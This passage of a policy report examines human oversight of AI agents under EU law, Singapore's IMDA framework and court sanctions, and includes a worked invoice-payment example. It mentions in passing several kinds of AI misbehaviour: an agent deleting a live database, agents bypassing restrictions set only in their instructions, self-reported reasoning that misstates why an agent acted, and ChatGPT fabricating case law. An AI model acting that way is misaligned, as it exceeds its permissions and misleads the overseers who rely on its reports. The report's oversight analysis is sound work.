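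In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer financial agents. Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Some of these products may need the FCA's authorisation before launch. The FCA also reminded firms that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). That makes it harder for a bank to blame the clerk who was watching the agent. However, Knight's chief executive was also formally responsible for the firm's controls and still signed the certificate without knowing that the router had no effective limit.

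## Human oversight as a duty in European law

The market access rule specifies which orders brokers' software must block. European law on AI relies more on people. It requires certain organisations to put a capable person in charge of an automated system, but gives little guidance on how to tell whether that person catches errors.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. According to the law firm TLT, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

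The word "solely" in Article 22 encourages rubber-stamping, as Green objected. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of software that recommends students for admission. If an employee makes the final choice, Article 22 appears not to apply, even if the employee closely follows the software's recommendations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving her credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer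 a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the court sent the case back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

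After SCHUFA, whether Article 22 applies depends on how staff use a score, and a bank can no longer avoid it by having a loan officer sign refusals unread. But the court gave no percentage for "strongly", so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether the article applies. Staff may also agree with a score because it is usually right, which is why Green objects to judging oversight by how often people disagree.

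### What counts as meaningful involvement

In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. California's privacy regulations are more specific, requiring the overseer to know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

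The Californian definition comes closest to describing the Allegheny screeners, who had the caller's report and the county's records as well as the score. None of the three definitions sets a minimum time for the review, though the Polish counsellors needed time as much as authority.

### What developers and deployers must provide

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

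*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human in the loop and Article 14 of the AI Act as calling for a human on the loop. It argues that Article 14 can still protect people better because it requires effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise emphasises that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, rather than merely someone present.

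Article 14 mainly concerns the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must design the system so that an overseer can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer builds oversight measures into the product where possible, and can leave others for the deployer to carry out.

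Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but do less to address the overseer's motives. Time might count as "support", but the Act does not mention it. Laux notes that the European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required "necessary resources", which would have made it easier to argue for more staff.

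The AI Act names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act makes developers responsible for awareness of the bias, although much of it comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A developer that displays a warning still cannot reduce a recruiter's daily quota, for example. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the manual mentions automation bias, but would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of it at a particular time.

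### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider two checks disproportionate.

Laux found no explanation in the draft Act for why two overseers are better than one. The rule might protect against a single overseer with bad motives. But Laux argues that if the aim is better judgment, the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain from combining opinions.

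That objection leaves out the requirement that both people agree, which gives each a veto. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, together they confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. Missing more true matches is acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest. A second reviewer helps less if both look at the same blurred photograph, because they are then likely to make the same mistake.

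### Later dates and missing standards

The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July (summarised by the law firm Cooley). Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

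One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast recorded before the postponement became law, Laux said that the international standard on human oversight was far from complete. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standard covering oversight was still a working draft early in 2026. Once the EU adopts its standards, authorities will presume that a developer who follows them complies with the Act. The European standard will therefore largely determine what "effective" oversight means in practice.

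Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. For systems it doesn't cover, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a human can actually take over. For example, a company buying a hiring agent could require the vendor to demonstrate that a recruiter can stop the agent halfway through a batch of rejections.

### Protecting staff who override

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi services. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions, and to ensure those people have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise an overseer for doing this work. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

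Suppose an app flags a courier for fraud because his phone appeared in two places at once. An employee thinks the cause is a faulty GPS signal and restores the account. If the courier turns out to have been cheating, the employee's manager will know who let him back in, but nobody may ever notice a wrongful suspension. The directive reduces this pressure to agree with the software, which the Polish counsellors also felt. It addresses reviewers' motives more directly than the AI Act does, although a platform could still discourage overrides by setting an hourly target for closed cases.

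EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress in August as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were expected to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. A directive generally imposes no duties on private companies until it is put into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, an overseer who restores the courier's account may therefore lack this protection.

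### One hiring agent, four steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to recruit a warehouse manager. The agent searches 2,000 online profiles and invites 50 people to apply. It ranks the 300 people who apply, emails rejections to the bottom 280 and books interviews for the other 20. A recruiter reads only those 20 applications.

| Step | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? | Do the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027? |
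|---|---|---|
| Searching for people to invite | Doubtful, since a missed invitation may not be significant enough | Yes, as part of recruitment |
| Ranking applicants | Probably, if the recruiter relies heavily on the ranking | Yes |
| Rejecting applicants | Yes, and the company needs an exception | Yes |
| Booking interviews | No | Yes, as part of the same agent, but perhaps not for a separate booking tool |

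The ranking row extends the SCHUFA ruling from credit to hiring. The 280 people at the bottom lose their chance because of their rank, much as OQ lost a loan because of her score. If the recruiter has two hours to confirm the 280 rejections, each applicant gets about 26 seconds, which a court could well call a token gesture.

Adding a recruiter would not take a hiring agent off the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what a system is for, which human involvement does not change. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) concludes that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

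The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, provided they do not profile people. A tool that only books interviews might qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their personal attributes would not. The vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the job among four agents, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

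It is less clear what effective oversight of this agent would involve. A recruiter who presses stop after the agent has sent 200 rejections can prevent only the remaining 80. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Article 14 would also oblige developers to support oversight in advance if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough. The agent could, for example, show the recruiter its ranking criteria before it starts and hold all rejections for a day.

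### Agents that are not on the list

The AI Act does not define "agent". As Nannini and colleagues point out, the same technology is high-risk when it screens CVs and subject only to transparency duties when it summarises meetings. The coding agent that deletes a company's live database is therefore not high-risk merely because of the damage it can do. The rent agent is probably not high-risk either, since charging a late fee is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. These agents are left to other laws, contracts and voluntary rules such as Singapore's framework for agents.

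General-purpose agents that can browse the web and send email are harder to classify, because classification depends on the purpose the developer intends, but the employer decides what to do with them. According to DLA Piper (2026), a developer that promotes its product for recruitment may not be able to avoid high-risk status just by excluding that use in its terms of service. It would need to exclude hiring clearly and consistently across all its documentation.

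Nannini and colleagues explain that if the developer does this and an employer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the employer may legally become the provider because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have to meet Article 14's design duties for a product whose inner workings it cannot change. The employer may therefore have to choose another product or stop using the agent for hiring.

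### What 1,411 professionals did with a biased tool

EU law relies on human overseers partly to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether they do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game about repaying borrowed money. The researchers then trained software to predict who had done well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with other details, and a "fair" version left those two out.

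Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no tool, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair tool. With the generic tool, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. They followed the generic tool as closely as the fair one, so any effect of the warning was too small to detect. This is a poor sign for a law that relies on overseers being aware of bias.

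The professionals did not follow either tool very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They probably weakened the generic tool's bias compared with letting it decide alone, but they weakened the fair tool's advice just as much, partly to suit their own preferences. The Allegheny screeners' departures from the score were more useful because they were more frequent when the score was wrong.

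The setting may explain some of this. The participants saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic tool had also used, so they had no independent evidence of the kind the screeners got from phone calls. They were also paid for picking good performers, which the generic tool predicted somewhat better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85%). In a real company, the possibility of a discrimination complaint would give them a reason to be more careful.

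Interviews with 13 participants suggest that an employer's priorities can outweigh that caution. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions. The company using the hiring agent could compare the shares of men and women who pass each stage. A recruiter looking at one pair of applicants can hardly tell whether the better grade reflects bias, but a gap across 300 applicants is easier to see.

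### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux, a legal researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposes that institutions plan for overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He draws on democratic theory, which holds that citizens can trust a government more readily when elections, courts and divided powers protect them from untrustworthy officials. Laux applies this both to people who help make a decision, such as the recruiter, and to those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor. His six principles would affect the hiring agent as follows.

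| Principle | Possible use with the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Justification | The company shows evidence that its recruiters can catch the agent's errors |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to be hired again |
| Collective decisions | Several recruiters judge borderline applicants |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single auditing body controls all the checks, and equally skilled bodies check one another |
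| Justiciability and accountability | Rejected applicants can appeal or go to court |
| Transparency | The company publishes how oversight works and how well overseers did in tests |

Laux wrote the principles mainly for public bodies and acknowledges that they can conflict. Rotating auditors keeps them independent, for example, but a new auditor knows less about the system. He expects all the principles to improve incentives but is less sure of their effect on competence.

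The first principle matters most, because the others are hard to apply well without knowing whether overseers catch errors. For this principle, Laux builds on Green's proposal to test people and tools together. On the podcast, he described an employer who gives an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and then ticks a box. The employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

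In 2023, Laux concluded that the draft AI Act did not require such tests. The final Act doesn't explicitly require them either. Laux wants technical standards to require developers and deployers to disclose how well overseers perform. The European standard is unfinished and could still include this requirement.

However, testing requires agreement on the right answer. People readily agree that a system should not injure anyone, but they disagree about what makes a shortlist fair. Laux warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about such questions. A company could avoid part of this problem by first testing whether recruiters notice plain mistakes, such as the agent overlooking a forklift licence on the second page of a CV.

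### Are the duties too vague or too costly?

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports the criticism that the AI Act makes oversight compulsory without precedent and leaves developers a lot of room for interpretation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that precision is difficult because nobody has established what counts as "safe enough", and because the quality of oversight depends on the person and the setting as well as the technology. Laux agrees that the duties are vague, but thinks a law covering so many kinds of system may not be able to be much more specific until there are standards.

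A precise rule could also require the wrong thing. For example, a minimum time per application might not reduce errors, as the Python programmers' results suggest. A standard that specified the result, such as a minimum catch rate on test cases, would leave employers free to find the best method.

Other critics share Green's demand for evidence. Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that use. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the Act to require tests of oversight. It acknowledges that people sometimes correct software successfully, but in the writers' own experiment, participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

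If a test shows that recruiters miss most of the agent's errors, removing the recruiters would leave the agent to decide alone, which Article 22 generally prohibits. The company would have to improve the oversight or stop using the agent for rejections. Requiring proof that oversight works would therefore keep some systems off the market, which is part of the requirement's purpose and a reason for businesses to resist it.

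The EU has already responded to complaints about the Act's burden. Besides the delay, the 2026 amendment eased requirements for some categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Testing would burden small employers most. If ten recruiters each review 100 old applications at three minutes apiece, the test takes 50 hours of work, while reading all 300 applications for the warehouse job without an agent would take 15.

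A developer could run the large test once, sharing the work among recruiters from several customers. Each employer would then need only a small check of its own, such as rereading 20 of the rejected applications blind, which would take about an hour.

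## Singapore's framework for agents and what employers are asked to do

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, issued a voluntary framework for AI agents. It recommends which actions a person should approve and how an employer can tell whether that person is still paying attention. The framework covers agents that pay a company's bills, which are probably not on the AI Act's high-risk list and so would not be covered by the Act's oversight duties.

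### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the framework in Davos on 22 January. Her ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that use agents. More than 60 companies commented on it, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May.

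IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. In the first part, the employer decides whether a job suits an agent and limits what the agent can access. In the second, the employer assigns responsibility and chooses which actions need approval. The third covers technical controls, testing, a gradual launch and monitoring, and the fourth covers what users need to know.

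The framework covers agents a company buys as well as those it builds, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA suggests that companies divide responsibility for agents among four groups. Leaders decide which jobs agents may do, which data they may use and how staff escalate problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security staff set basic protections and try to break them. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults. None of these duties includes giving reviewers enough time. PwC Singapore comes closer in a case study about agents that draft sections of internal reports. Subject specialists check the drafts, but a separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring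 proper oversight.

If the agent comes from a vendor, the contract should specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the vendor cannot supply basic controls or records of what the agent did, IMDA advises the employer to consider another product or give the agent a smaller job.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and counts payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletion as irreversible. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a request for approval, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The framework is not quite consistent about payments. Its list of checkpoints includes payments of any size, but in its description of more autonomous agents, a person approves only payments above a preset amount. For a company with thousands of small invoices, the choice between these two rules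 largely determines how much work the agent saves.

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that employers could require reviewers to justify their decision in writing, whether they approve or reject the action. The Polish job centres required a justification only when staff changed the software's result, which made agreeing easier. If the system cannot reach a reviewer, it should refuse the action.

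### Two numbers that can mislead

IMDA considers automation bias a growing problem because people trust reliable agents more. It recommends training reviewers in an agent's typical failures, choosing people who know the subject and regularly auditing their approvals. Version 1.5 added two numbers to track. A low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and short response times may mean they are biased or tired.

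Both numbers are ambiguous. As with Claude Code's approval rate, a low override rate may only mean that the agent seldom makes mistakes. Long response times do not prove that people reviewed well, since the Python programmers missed some silent defects even on tasks that took them a long time.

Changes over time may reveal more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or fail to slow down when the work gets more complex. They also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. For example, a clerk who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait a minute before approving.

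### What the researchers add

Passi and Singh want employers to secure audit rights before they adopt an agent. These include access to the records of any incident, the right to an independent assessment and clear terms on how long the vendor keeps data. The employer should also define in advance what counts as an incident, and the definition should cover using the wrong method, as the agent did when it let one fly represent the group.

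They also want employers to specify who can halt the agent, withdraw its credentials, demand a rerun or contest its output. These people need training and dedicated time, so that reviewing isn't simply added to a full workload. Individual users would have clear controls, teams would have a routine for reviewing work and passing problems up, and the organisation would run audits and keep records.

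Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, focus on keeping overseers able to do the job. They recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and training reviewers to notice when their own attention is failing. They also say that nobody should approve work if they benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. Finally, they propose deliberate pauses, in which a reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

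Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to worry about tired reviewers. If a vendor treats approvals as successes when it trains the next version of an agent, careless approvals could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making mistakes even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed this possible feedback loop.

Neither proposal specifies how much work one reviewer can handle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that employers set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down or pause less important agents, or the employer should add reviewers.

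### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building-supplies company with 200 employees receives 3,000 invoices a month. An agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery record, and schedules the payment. The company's figures are invented.

The finance director sets the spending limit. The agent may pay an invoice without approval if it is under £1,000, matches the order and delivery, and comes from a known supplier whose bank details have not changed. About 100 invoices a day qualify, averaging £300 each, so a daily ceiling of £40,000 leaves some room above the usual total of £30,000. The accounting system or the bank should enforce these limits. IMDA warns in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that an agent may bypass or "forget" a restriction that exists only in its instructions.

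Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms, and the agent never receives the bank account numbers.

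In the invoice company, three accounts clerks review the invoices the agent may not pay by itself. One clerk reviews an ordinary case, such as an invoice that is £40 more than the order. If the supplier is new, the bank details have changed or the amount is over £20,000, two people check the invoice separately. For changed bank details, one of them phones the supplier on a number already in the company's files. The manager who ordered the goods cannot be a reviewer, and the clerks have no target for the number of invoices they clear.

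Each clerk reviews at most ten ordinary cases an hour, with a ten-minute break. When the queue is too long, payments wait. Most suppliers allow several weeks for payment, so a day's delay does little harm.

Any clerk can pause the agent, and the finance manager can cancel its access to the bank. Only the finance manager can restart the agent, so a clerk with a backlog cannot restart it just to catch up. All payments go out at 5 p.m., so a clerk who notices a problem at noon can hold that day's payments instead of asking the bank to recover the money.

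For each invoice, the log keeps the documents, the agent's match, the software version and the limits in force. If someone reviewed the invoice, the log also records their name, how long they took and how many cases were waiting. Nobody can delete an entry, and the contract gives the company access to the vendor's own records after an incident. The log can also include the agent's account of its reasoning, but IMDA and Reid and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect why an agent acted.

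If the agent pays a fraudster, the company will usually still owe the real supplier and may have to recover the loss from others. Inside the company, the finance director is responsible if the limit was too high or the queue too long. A clerk who approved new bank details without phoning the supplier is responsible for that, provided there was time to call. The vendor is responsible for software faults as far as the contract allows. A record of the queue shows whether the clerk had a fair chance to catch the mistake, which makes it harder to turn the clerk into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

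### How many people the work takes

Without the agent, a clerk processes five invoices an hour, so 3,000 invoices a month take 600 hours. With the agent, 2,000 go out without prior review and people deal with the other 1,000.

| Work for people | Checks a month | Checks an hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices before payment, plus 50 planted errors | 850 | 10 | 85 |
| 100 high-risk invoices, two people each | 200 | 4 | 50 |
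| Sample of automatic payments, redone without seeing the agent's answer | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Invoices set aside for practice without the agent | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Training, log reviews and investigation of errors | | | 25 |
| Total | | | 200 |

The agent therefore saves 400 hours a month. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if people must review every action. Here, reviewing the 2,000 routine invoices before payment would take 200 hours and halve the saving.

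If a full-time job is 150 hours a month, the remaining work amounts to one and a third jobs. The company needs more people than that, because high-risk invoices require two reviewers and somebody has to cover holidays. Three clerks could each spend a little under half their time on it, including about 85 minutes of ordinary reviews a day. Unlike a full-time reviewer, they would have other work to rotate to.

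Most of the saving comes from invoices that nobody checks before payment, so the company needs to know whether those invoices are as safe as it assumed. The monthly sample of 100 is a weak test at first, because even if all 100 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, or 60 wrong payments a month. After a year without an error in the sample, the upper limit would be about 0.25%, or five a month. The company would be safer reviewing every invoice in the first few months and relaxing the rule as evidence accumulates, which fits IMDA's advice to introduce agents gradually.

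### Which measures have evidence behind them

The spending limit is the best supported measure because it works even when nobody is paying attention. Knight Capital's losses show how expensive a missing limit can be. Human approval has a weaker and more mixed record, judging from the experiments by Anthropic and Yan.

Training alone may not achieve much, since a language model misled the doctors even though they had taken a course on AI. Feedback on actual mistakes looks more promising. The Python programmers did better after learning which of their early solutions were wrong, though practice may also have helped.

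Breaks and rotation are reasonable responses to fatigue, but evidence that attention declines does not show that a ten-minute break restores it. The argument for regular unaided work is also incomplete because the evidence of deskilling in colonoscopy is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research on AI-assisted decisions to support having people record their own decision before seeing the machine's. They also note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. An employer might therefore require recording a decision first only for high-risk invoices.

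Audit rights matter most after something has gone wrong, so a short trial could hardly test them. They also help only if someone uses them. Uber recorded its safety drivers, for example, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

IMDA's case studies describe how companies oversee agents more than the results of that oversight. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is not allowed to handle the other 10%. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not what share of the agent's errors the engineers and auditors caught.

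Neither IMDA nor the two research proposals report testing breaks, rotation, skill exercises or regular planted errors on people who supervise agents. One key priority in the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), is research on when oversight shifts and where risk management works in real use.

### Planted errors and airport scanners

Airport security already has a way to measure how well people watch for rare threats. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. It then displays a message identifying the image as a test and showing whether the screener caught it. The airport knows which bags contain test images, so it can calculate a catch rate, which it cannot do for real weapons.

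The tests may also help screeners miss fewer targets, because planted images make targets more common. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. Reid and colleagues would also replay old cases. They would first give people plenty of time to work out the right answers, then see what reviewers catch at their normal workload.

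In the invoice company, the software could show a clerk a false bank account number and make sure that no money is sent if the clerk approves it. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were also harmless. The software should reveal the test as soon as the clerk decides, so that the clerk knows which errors were the agent's. This partly answers Bainbridge's concern that artificial failures would make operators distrust the computer.

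With fifty tests a month, each of the three clerks gets about 17. A clerk who catches 12 has caught 71%, but with so few tests the clerk's true catch rate could be from about 44% to 90%. The company can use the monthly result for the whole team, but it should wait at least six months before comparing individuals.

Baggage screeners look for a fairly small set of dangerous objects, but an agent's errors vary more. If every planted error is a wrong account number, clerks will learn to check account numbers and may neglect duplicate invoices. Mistakes from the company's past would make better tests. Even then, the effect on attention may be brief, as it seemed to be after a visible failure in the Python experiment.

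### Do these duties cancel the savings?

Employers buy agents to save labour, and in this example oversight takes a third of the time the work used to take. Even if each ordinary review took as long as processing the invoice by hand, the monthly total would rise only from 200 to 285 hours, still less than half of the original 600.

The double checks are also cheap compared with the losses they could prevent. At £20 an hour, 50 hours of checking a month costs £1,000, so the checks pay for themselves if they stop one misdirected payment of £20,000 every 20 months.

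The objection is stronger when not much of the work is routine. If a lawyer has to reread every source behind a contract that an agent drafted, checking the contract may take as long as writing it. In some jobs, however, an agent saves enough time to leave plenty for review. In another of IMDA's case studies, an agent made by Cyber Sierra cut the time a Hong Kong financial institution spent answering security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Even with 40 hours of checking, the institution would keep most of that saving.

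Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. Some employers may still expect the need for these measures to pass as staff get used to agents, much as people learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. People may still adapt somewhat if they get feedback, but clerks have little to learn from if their employer never checks approved invoices.

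### Firms with one bookkeeper

A small firm cannot rotate reviewers or assign two people to each risky payment, but it also has less to review. In a firm with 150 invoices a month, the agent could prepare the payments and the owner could release them through the bank. At ten an hour, this would take the owner 15 hours a month, compared with 30 by hand. An outside accountant could redo a few invoices each month and confirm any change of bank details.

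Planted errors would be of little use to such a firm, because five a month are too few to show how often the owner catches them. The vendor could instead run the tests across hundreds of small customers and publish the overall result. This would show whether its approval screen works for people like the owner, though not whether this owner is careful.

Insurance cannot yet make up for weak oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for pricing the risk of agents' failures as still at an early stage. A firm that cannot manage even a basic review should not let an agent make payments. IMDA accepts that software that follows fixed rules is better suited to some jobs, and matching small invoices to orders may often be one of them.

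### A British proposal for an international agreement

An employer that does not want to pay for 200 hours of oversight can ignore voluntary guidance. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

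This is an attempt to turn a widely shared principle into policy, but it creates no duties for employers yet. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A compact that only required human control would not settle questions the invoice company had to answer, such as how many cases a clerk can review in an hour. The parts on disclosure and independent checks could be more useful if they also covered the people who supervise AI. For example, governments could ask large employers to publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

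## Holding a named person responsible in courts and open-source projects

Governments are still discussing what human control of AI should mean, but courts and open-source projects already hold people responsible for work that AI produced. A lawyer who files a document must have checked it, and a programmer who contributes code must usually be able to explain it. Both courts and projects penalise people who fail to check the work, but leave them to find the time and skill to do so.

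### What a lawyer's signature means

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes hallucinate, inventing decisions with plausible names and quotations. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, explains that under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules and guidance from the American Bar Association (ABA), the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if a legal research tool supplied the citation. The ABA also expects law firm managers to set clear policies on AI. It doesn't prescribe how much checking is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task.

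In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's request to dismiss an injury claim. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

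In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel based the penalty partly on their failure as gatekeepers and their decision to "double down" instead of admitting the mistake.

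### Fines, costs and suspensions

By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 587 American cases of this kind involving lawyers. In 116, the lawyer received a professional sanction. In 158, the lawyer had to pay a fine or put money towards the opponent's legal fees. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In Canada, an Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

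A $3,000 penalty may not be enough to make checking worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose that checking a brief properly takes ten hours at $300 an hour, and that a lawyer who skips this has a one in ten chance of being caught with a fake citation. Checking then costs $3,000, while the expected penalty for skipping it is $300. A suspension or a public order naming the lawyer is a much bigger threat, and a licensed profession can impose both.

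Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to report mistakes they discover, which helps the court more than a record that looks perfect only because nobody checked it.

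### What the count can show

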